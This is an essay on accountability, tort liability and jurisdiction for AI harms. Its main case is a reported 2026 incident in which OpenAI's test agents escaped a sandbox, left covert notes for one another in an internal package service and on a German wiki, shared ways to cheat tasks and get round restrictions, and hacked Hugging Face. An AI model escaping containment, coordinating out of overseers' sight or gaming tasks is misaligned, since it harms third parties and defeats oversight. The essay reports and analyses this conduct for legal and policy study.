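Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the usual definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator, that can question, judge and penalise the actor. A company that publishes a frank report on its own mistakes is being open about them, but it is not accountable if nobody can question it further or penalise it.

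The outside review of the July attack falls short of this definition. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before then, so the review covered the worst week and left out most of the decisions that led up to it. The reviewers could publish harsh findings but could not penalise anyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could ask a court to impose consequences. His office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence.

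Accountability differs from attribution, which only identifies the actor. It also differs from moral responsibility, which concerns whether somebody deserves blame. A minister may have to answer to parliament for an official's error that the minister could not have prevented, and a person may deserve blame for something no forum ever hears about. Legal liability is a duty to pay or accept a penalty, and a company can often meet it by settling a claim without explaining anything.

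### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody is to blame.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have known that it might happen.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, and neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict that.
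3. For some of the machine's acts, therefore, neither of them had the control or the knowledge that responsibility requires.
4. The machine itself is not a fit object of blame.
5. For those acts, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmer cannot foresee what such a weapon will choose to attack, and may have warned the army about this. The commander's orders do not determine the choice, and punishing the machine achieves nothing because it cannot suffer. Sparrow added the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded from this gap in responsibility that armies should not use these weapons, and his argument does not excuse anyone who already has.

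The third step of the argument is wrong, because people can be responsible for taking a risk without predicting how it will turn out. We blame drunk drivers even though they don't know whom they will hit. A manager who starts a hacking test with the safeguards off is also taking a risk, even if nobody can say which server the agents will enter. Matthias could answer that every driver knows cars can injure people, whereas a developer may have no idea that a model has a dangerous ability. That is fair, but it leaves a much smaller responsibility gap, limited to abilities that nobody had reason to suspect.

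### Was the harm foreseeable?

In law, the accountability gap comes from negligence, the usual ground for claiming compensation after an accident. A victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm and that this failure caused the loss. If nobody could have foreseen what the model was able to do, nobody was negligent, and the victim bears the loss. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, names foreseeability and causation as the two points where AI makes this law hard to apply. In the July incident, causation was fairly easy to establish because OpenAI's files matched Hugging Face's, so foreseeability is the harder question.

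Courts have long held that a defendant can be liable without having foreseen the exact accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp went into the hole, the vapour exploded, and an eight-year-old boy suffered severe burns. The explosion was a freak event, but the House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, and the boy won.

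The July attack looks similar. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, in a sandbox cut off from the internet. OpenAI lists "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" among the risks its controls were there to address, so it had foreseen this kind of hazard, even though nobody at the company knew of the particular software flaw that let the agents out.

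Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes it. Any harm is foreseeable if the description is "AI may hurt someone", but almost none is if the description is as detailed as "agents will pass notes in directory names and then exploit an unknown flaw". Judges choose a level of detail between these by comparing the case with past ones. This works tolerably for hacking, where there are decades of cases, but much less well for an ability that no earlier model had.

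### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

A negligence claim would also depend on what the company's people knew and did. The main facts come from OpenAI's own technical report. The report's "message board" consisted of notes that agents left for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that stored software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Let the evaluation run |
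| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network; responders found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that it had been under administrator-level attack | Took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 5–7 July | No new signs reported | Blocked the known flaws, told Artifactory's maker, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
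| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the link with Hugging Face | Blocked ExploitGym from running |
| 23–29 July | A remaining copy of the model was still in use | Shut down the model family's known workloads on 23 July, stopped the model's training and use on 25 July, and shut the last copy on 29 July |

*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) stresses the decision to let the evaluation run in May. The decision to resume on 7 July looks worse. By then responders knew that agents had taken over a service meant to help contain them, and had spent two days on repairs. Agents were back on the internet the next day. In OpenAI's favour, it had repaired the flaws it knew about, and the agents used a different one. OpenAI also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the message board.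 This is a weak excuse, because on-call responders had found the board on 27 June, and courts generally treat what employees learn on the job as the company's knowledge. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that words such as "rogue" hide this sequence. They argue that agents have no independent intent, that managers set the goals and limits, and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour help the company's defence. They count 64 days from the first observation to the last shutdown. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

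They are right about the decisions, though they overstate some of the evidence. Their entry for 27 June has roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages on the board, but Wijk and colleagues give that figure for 7 to 13 July, so on-call staff in June may have been looking at a much smaller group. Nguyen and colleagues also see no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI could certainly switch the agents off, but it failed to keep them inside the sandbox while they ran, even after the July repairs.

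Other investigators have good reasons to study the models. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That finding would matter to a court deciding what reasonable care required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report included essentially none of the models' verbatim reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning.

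The two inquiries also overlap in a way that is awkward for OpenAI. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had trained while the first board existed. By leaving that board in place, OpenAI may have taught the model to look for another, in which case the company's decisions would have partly caused the model's behaviour. Only somebody who had studied the behaviour would know to ask about this.

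### Strict liability

Suppose OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and the agents had still escaped. Under negligence law, anyone they harmed would get nothing from the company, a problem Hawthorne raises in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* for cases where reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties.

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a $1 million precaution would remove a 2 percent chance of a $100 million loss, the expected loss is $2 million and skipping the precaution is negligent. If the chance is only 0.5 percent, the expected loss falls to $500,000 and skipping it is reasonable. With a new model, nobody knows the probability with any confidence, and the company usually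 knows more about it than the victim who has to prove it.

Strict liability avoids this calculation. Anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that this would move the risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue. Because developers would have to pay even if they had taken every precaution a court would expect, they would also have a reason to look for precautions that no judge would have thought of. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an incentive to find risks and build protections before release. The July agents did their damage during internal testing, so a rule limited to released products would not have covered it.

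Strict liability still requires some foresight. In *Cambridge Water* (1994), solvent from an English tannery had seeped into a borehole that supplied drinking water. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable, because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen that kind of damage. The American Law Institute's summary of the law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Courts following these rules would ask whether running such tests was foreseeably dangerous, which is much easier to prove than that OpenAI could have foreseen the particular escape. The requirement of physical harm is a bigger obstacle, since copied datasets and stolen credentials probably don't qualify. A legislature that wanted strict liability for AI agents would have to write a law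 that covers digital harm.

### Pricing harm that nobody could pay for

The law professor Gabriel Weil has done most to extend these ideas to catastrophes. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) identified two faults in current law. It requires provable negligence, and it greatly limits punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish or deter. He explained in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that some harms are "practically non-compensable". Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and an accident that killed a million people would produce an award that no company could pay and no plausible insurance policy would cover. A developer that cares only about money therefore has little reason to guard against the worst outcomes.

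Weil proposes charging developers for those outcomes earlier, when a smaller harm occurs. If an activity has a chance q of causing a harm that courts can handle, and an expected loss E from catastrophes they cannot, then adding damages of D = E/q to each smaller case makes the developer's expected extra payment equal E. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a testing programme has a 1 percent chance each year of an incident like July's, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion.

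| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected loss, E | Added damages per incident, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 billion |

The logic is sound, and it deals with the problem that a bankrupt or extinct defendant cannot pay. But the result depends almost entirely on a probability that experts disagree about, so two juries could hear honest witnesses and reach awards that differ by a factor of ten thousand. Leaving the catastrophe out is not neutral either, because it sets D at zero. A legislature could at least make the charges predictable by fixing a schedule in advance. Without one, American courts would struggle to make such awards, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

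In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil conceded that existing tort law, the law on compensation for civil wrongs, does too little to deter very large harms. He argued that liability still suits AI because the harms it causes should be fairly easy to trace to particular systems and their developers. That holds for what happened in July, but much less well for an attacker who runs an open-weight model in private. In October, Weil was still calling for changes to the law (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026).

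### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, on grounds that avoid much of this difficulty. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets officials act against interference with rights that a community shares. Florida, by contrast, included negligence and strict liability claims in an earlier suit over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

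Deception may be California's strongest claim, because a judge can compare OpenAI's statements with its practice without deciding what anyone could have predicted about a model. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, knowing this was false.

Nuisance is harder to prove. When California cities and counties won a nuisance case over lead paint, *People v ConAgra* (2017), they had to show that the makers had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta will probably need similar proof of knowledge, and his complaint seems written with that in mind. It describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. Under this argument, the unpredictability that creates the responsibility gap becomes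 a reason to hold the company responsible, because it knew about the problem and should have acted on it.

In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Because the severity of the incidents is unknown, the larger number is better evidence of how little outsiders knew than of how much damage the agents did. Bonta further alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld details of the full set of incidents. If so, the forum could question OpenAI but could not get proper answers, and a court will have to decide whether to compel them.

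California is asking the court to order the defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to stop the practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants repayment of money improperly obtained, surrender of profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Counting 80 incidents once against each defendant gives $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counts misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants. The orders probably matter more than the money, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

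OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said that OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His objection has some force as a point about fairness, but it is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most other owners lacked them too. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. The reply may even help California, because the next escape is foreseeable if every lab knows that its agents escape, and the case for strict liability is stronger if no lab can prevent it.

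### Governments as operators

In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) considers liability a weak tool if governments nationalise the leading labs. He points out that many governments will be immune from liability suits and that officials respond more to political pressure than to damages.

The record on state cyberattacks supports his pessimism. In a study of October 2026, Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations that governments or major security firms had attributed to states. They found that technical attribution was fairly strong across the group, while compensation, legal consequences and changes in governance were close to absent. They then scored each operation for meaningful human control, meaning how far people understood the system (U), could predict its actions (P), could override it (O), had time to intervene (T) and could audit it afterwards (A). Each item runs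 from 0 to 1:

score = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

An operation passes if its score reaches a threshold that rises with the chance that a target is civilian. When that chance is 85 percent, the threshold is 0.875. All eleven scores fall short, ranging from 0.19 for Industroyer2, a thwarted 2022 attack, to 0.66 for Volt Typhoon.

The scores are less reliable than they look. Nayak and colleagues chose the weights for illustration and took attribution as given. Where public reports did not cover a point, they gave the lowest score. They describe this as a bias against their finding, but it favours the finding, which is that scores are low. Their only independent check used three instances of a language model as raters. The raters agreed that all eleven operations fail, but they also failed an imaginary, well-governed defensive system that the researchers had designed to pass, so the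 test did not separate good practice from bad. The observation about the lack of consequences is more useful, though somewhat overstated, since the European Union sanctioned the Russian military unit behind NotPetya in 2020.

The study also excludes attacks that are not attributable to a state, so it does not cover the July intrusion. The scale would have been a poor guide to it anyway. OpenAI might have scored quite well on override, audit and time, because it could stop its agents at any time, kept extensive logs and had days to act, but its staff decided not to use the means of control they had.

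In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states pay for the harm when their autonomous weapons misfire, because individuals rarely have the intent that a war crime requires in such cases. Victims could then be compensated without anyone being found guilty. Her proposal applies to states that use the weapons, so private testing needs another rule.

### What a state owes for its companies

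That rule is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm to other states. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration (1938 and 1941), fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada responsible, awarded damages and set limits on the smelter's emissions. Canada had agreed in advance to pay for proven damage, so the case is a weaker precedent for states that have not agreed to pay than people often suppose.

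In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn of mines in its waters, although the Court never established who had laid them. Two British warships had struck the mines in 1946, and dozens of sailors died. The Court concluded that Albania must have known of the mines because it watched that coast so closely. It added that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but that such control lets the injured state rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

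Both cases concerned hazards that people understood. Scientists could measure sulphur dioxide, and navies knew what mines did. If a state's duty begins only when it knows of a specific danger, a government that avoids looking inside its AI companies faces less legal risk than one that inspects them. Lawyers reduce this incentive by also counting what a state should have known, but they have not removed it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial guide to international law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought states have no duty to monitor for such harm. Some governments doubt that due diligence binds them in cyberspace at all.

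The law of the sea offers a better model for unknown hazards. In 2011 an international tribunal advised on states' duties regarding companies that mine the deep seabed, an activity whose full effects were unknown. It said that due diligence becomes stricter as activities become riskier and as knowledge grows, and that it requires precaution where the evidence is incomplete but there are plausible signs of danger. Applied to AI, this standard would require a state to make a serious effort to find out what its companies' systems can do, but the state would not be at fault merely for failing to predict it. Reasonable steps might include requiring tests before risky training or use, requiring prompt reports when agents escape, and creating a legal power to stop a run, none of which depends on forecasting the next model's abilities.

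The United States would find it harder to plead ignorance after July 2026 than before. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. If a foreign government can prove such an attack and serious harm from it, it could ask what Washington knew about the earlier escapes and did in response. Governments also need rules that cover unreleased models. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover it. A government that supervises only the models on sale would learn of such a prototype by being attacked, as Hugging Face did.

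## Jurisdiction: which state may make and enforce the rules

A government that wants to examine an unreleased model needs legal authority over somebody who can give it access. If a company builds the model in California, the United States has that authority. Almost every other country has to argue for it, even though agents that escape a test there can damage computers anywhere.

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into the powers to prescribe (make rules), adjudicate (judge cases) and enforce, for instance by arresting someone, seizing property or shutting down a machine. States often have the power to prescribe without the power to enforce. France can make it a crime to attack a French hospital's network from anywhere in the world, but French police cannot arrest an attacker in Vietnam without Vietnam's consent.

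### The accepted grounds

To prescribe, a state needs a recognised link to the person or the conduct. Four links matter most for AI.

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens on its soil, including acts that only begin or end there.
- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A company usually has the nationality of the state where its founders registered it.
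- **Effects.** A state may regulate conduct abroad that causes substantial harm at home.
- **Protection of vital interests.** A state may regulate what foreigners do abroad if it threatens the state's security or basic functions, as forging its currency does. It need not wait for the damage.

The classic case is *Lotus* (1927). A French steamer hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing several Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice held, on its president's casting vote, that no rule forbade the prosecution, partly because the collision took effect on a Turkish ship. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, so Turkey could try the officer only because he had sailed on to Constantinople.

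Claims of jurisdiction over conduct abroad have since become common. The International Law Commission, in the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), linked their growth partly to multinational companies and to people moving across borders. Enforcement has changed much less, because few governments let foreign police search offices or seize servers on their soil. A single AI service may have engineers in one country, chips in several others and customers in a hundred. Its provider can also copy the model to a new data centre in less time than a court needs to schedule a hearing.

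Uncertainty about capabilities especially weakens the effects ground. In *Alcoa* (1945), the court applied American competition law to agreements made abroad if the companies had intended to affect American imports and had done so. In *Intel* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice asked whether an immediate and substantial effect in Europe was foreseeable. These tests work for price-fixing, because the effect of cartels on prices is well understood, and after an AI attack, when the victim can point to the damage. But a foreign government would struggle to show what effect a model will have before it exists. The protective ground does not require damage, but a government must still identify the threat.

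### One attack, four states

Suppose a Canadian company trains a model and runs it for customers on rented servers in Singapore. A man in Brazil uses the model to run an agent, and the agent destroys the records of a shipping firm in Japan.

| State | Ground | What it can do alone | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (developer) | Territory, nationality | Regulate training and release; hear claims against the developer; order it to close the account or withdraw the model | Arrest the operator; seize the servers |
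| Singapore (servers) | Territory | Regulate the data centre; seize the servers or switch them off | Stop the model from running in another country |
| Brazil (operator) | Territory, nationality | Arrest and try the operator; seize his computers and money | Withdraw the model |
| Japan (victim) | Territory, effects | Make the attack a crime; hear the firm's claim; penalise the developer's business in Japan | Arrest, seize or switch off anything outside Japan |

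Japan suffered the harm but can do the least about it. It could charge the operator, but Brazil's constitution forbids the extradition of native-born citizens, so Japan would have to persuade Brazil to try him. Even if the shipping firm won its case in Tokyo, it would still need a court in Canada or Brazil to collect the money.

Canada has the most enforcement power, although its officials have no physical access to the servers. A Canadian regulator can order the company to act, and the company's engineers can close the account or withdraw the model remotely. States often enforce rules across borders in this way. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities can require a provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Singapore can cut electricity to the servers, but it has to know which ones to switch off, and the company could restart the model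 elsewhere within minutes.

Timing also favours Canada, which was the only one of the four states with an obvious ground to intervene while the company was training the model. Japan's claim became strong only once the records were gone. But Canada also gets the jobs and tax revenue from the developer, so it may be the least inclined to use its authority.

### The German wiki

A real case from 2026 involved fewer states. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), two researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. From May, the agents used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When the moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud,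 which has data centres in dozens of countries, so the agents could have been running in almost any of them.

OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so the United States had authority over the company in both roles. Germany had a territorial claim if the wiki's owner or server was there, but its criminal law would have been hard to apply. That law punishes unlawfully altering data only if the person intended to do it, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this. It would also have been hard to apply because the wiki let anybody edit it.

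The European Commission took up the case instead. Its spokesman said it was investigating and had received an incident report from OpenAI (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code's reporting deadlines did not cover this kind of event.

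No government is known to have acted between May and September. Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks before the researchers published their findings. Even a government with full jurisdiction over the company could not have acted in that time unless somebody had told it about the incident.

### The EU AI Act and foreign developers

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers and business users of AI systems if people in the EU use the output. The first rule is based on territory, and the second comes close to claiming jurisdiction over foreign conduct because of its effects in the EU. Most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU, so regulators have somebody within reach. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models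 up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

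The EU claimed this authority without knowing what the models could do. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold regulators can apply without forecasting the model's abilities. Regulators have had little more information since. The AI Office questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It sent the questions because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report.

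The main objection to applying the EU AI Act to these incidents is that it regulates products. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent on the open internet is certainly in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial, which an escape does not fit well.

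In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. This is persuasive for a model that later goes on sale, but much less so for a prototype that never does, like the main model in the July attack. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on models still in testing.

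The EU AI Act also does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes. OpenAI filed no formal report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

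A recall would not help much in these cases either, because it takes a model away from European customers, and a prototype in a Californian laboratory has none. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the provider fixes the problem. The EU has leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic mainly because both want to keep selling their other models in Europe.

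### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

The United States got a much faster result from a weaker legal claim. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Mythos 5 was available to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, a similar model with added safeguards, had gone on general release three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

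Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Of the four grounds, territory and nationality supported the United States because Anthropic is an American company, and the United States was also acting to protect a vital interest.

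The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the models could do. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company also reviewed a report that it believed had led to the order and found that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

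Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed no other department had done a review and said the law did not require one.

A government may reasonably change its mind about a model it has already tested, because a new bypass can reveal abilities that the tests missed. But the decision should depend on how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether other public models had the same capability, including open-weight models that remained unrestricted. If so, the order withheld Fable 5 from defenders without taking much away from attackers.

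The order faces serious legal objections. The department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Fable 5's customers use it remotely. Mayer Brown's lawyers add that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would grant the power that Lutnick apparently assumed he already had. The department often sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

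Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. The order covered a French engineer defending a hospital but not an American criminal. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis thinks this was a result of the legal tool the government used. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everybody. It seems to have had no clear and immediate power to stop Americans from using an American model at home, so it used export control, which applies to foreigners. Christakis therefore rejects the charge by French politicians that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. He is probably right about the motive, but European hospitals and banks still lost the models, and their governments had no say.

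On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls. They had lasted eighteen days, far less than courts usually take to decide whether a department has exceeded its powers.

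A second order of this kind could leave a company unable to obey both the American government and the EU. The AI Office can now demand access to a model to evaluate it, but its officials are foreign nationals, so under such an order Anthropic would need an American licence to give them access. The two sets of rules have not conflicted so far because the American controls ended a month before the AI Office's powers began. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, see irreconcilable conflicts between European, American and Chinese rules, and note that China extended the foreign reach of its Cybersecurity Law in January 2026.

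### American states and the federal government

American states also claim authority, based on their general power to protect their residents. California has a second basis, since most of the leading developers are located there. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York passed a similar law. California is also suing OpenAI under older statutes.

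California legislators wrote their law without knowing what the next models would be able to do, and the law does not depend on that knowledge. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The last duty covers unreleased prototypes, which European law does not clearly cover. However, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the July attack would not have qualified on that basis.

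The federal government's claim to jurisdiction rests on the Constitution, which lets Congress regulate commerce between states and makes valid federal law override state law, but Congress has to pass such a law first. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an executive order, which cannot repeal a state law by itself. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them.

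Opponents of the state laws say that developers cannot follow fifty sets of rules, and that the strictest state ends up regulating the whole country because nobody trains a separate model for California. The second complaint is accurate but may not succeed in court. In *National Pork Producers Council v Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork sold in the state, although most of the farmers who had to change their methods were outside California. A better objection is that states have little access to classified intelligence and cannot negotiate with China. But the June order showed that the federal government had few tools of its own. If it removed the state laws without replacing them, it would rely mainly on voluntary agreements and on export controls designed to restrict foreigners.

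### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it controlled access to every copy. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, everyone who downloads it has a complete copy, and an order to the developer does not affect those copies. In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Somebody posted the weights online about a week later, and Meta's takedown notices did not get them back. Publishing a model can also remove the legal basis for regulating it, because American export rules generally exclude material that is already public.

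Suppose the man in Brazil had run a published model on his own computer. Only Brazil could stop him, and it would first have to find him. Canada could punish the developer for releasing the model, but could not withdraw it or close an account. Singapore would have no part in the case.

Rules for open-weight models therefore have to work before release, when people know least about what the model can do. Users can also train away its safeguards afterwards. Suppose, hypothetically, that tests miss a dangerous ability that then causes $20 million of harm a month. A company that notices after one month can withdraw a model it hosts, which limits the loss to $20 million. If the weights are public and defenders need five years to catch up, the loss is $1.2 billion, or sixty times as much. To keep the expected loss the same, the tests before an open release must miss such abilities one-sixtieth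 as often. If one miss in five is tolerable for the hosted model, only one in 300 is tolerable for the open one, and nobody has shown that current tests are that good.

*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, defends open models because outsiders can audit them independently. Since June, these models have had another attraction for Europeans, because a hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep it whatever Washington decides. Regulators cannot recall a downloaded model, and this also protects its users from a foreign government.

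### Leverage from chips and data centres

A common argument is that states can still regulate a published model through the hardware it needs, most of which a few states control. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC produces most of those chips. The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, which extends nationality-based jurisdiction from people and companies to objects. Cloud companies can refuse or cut off customers.

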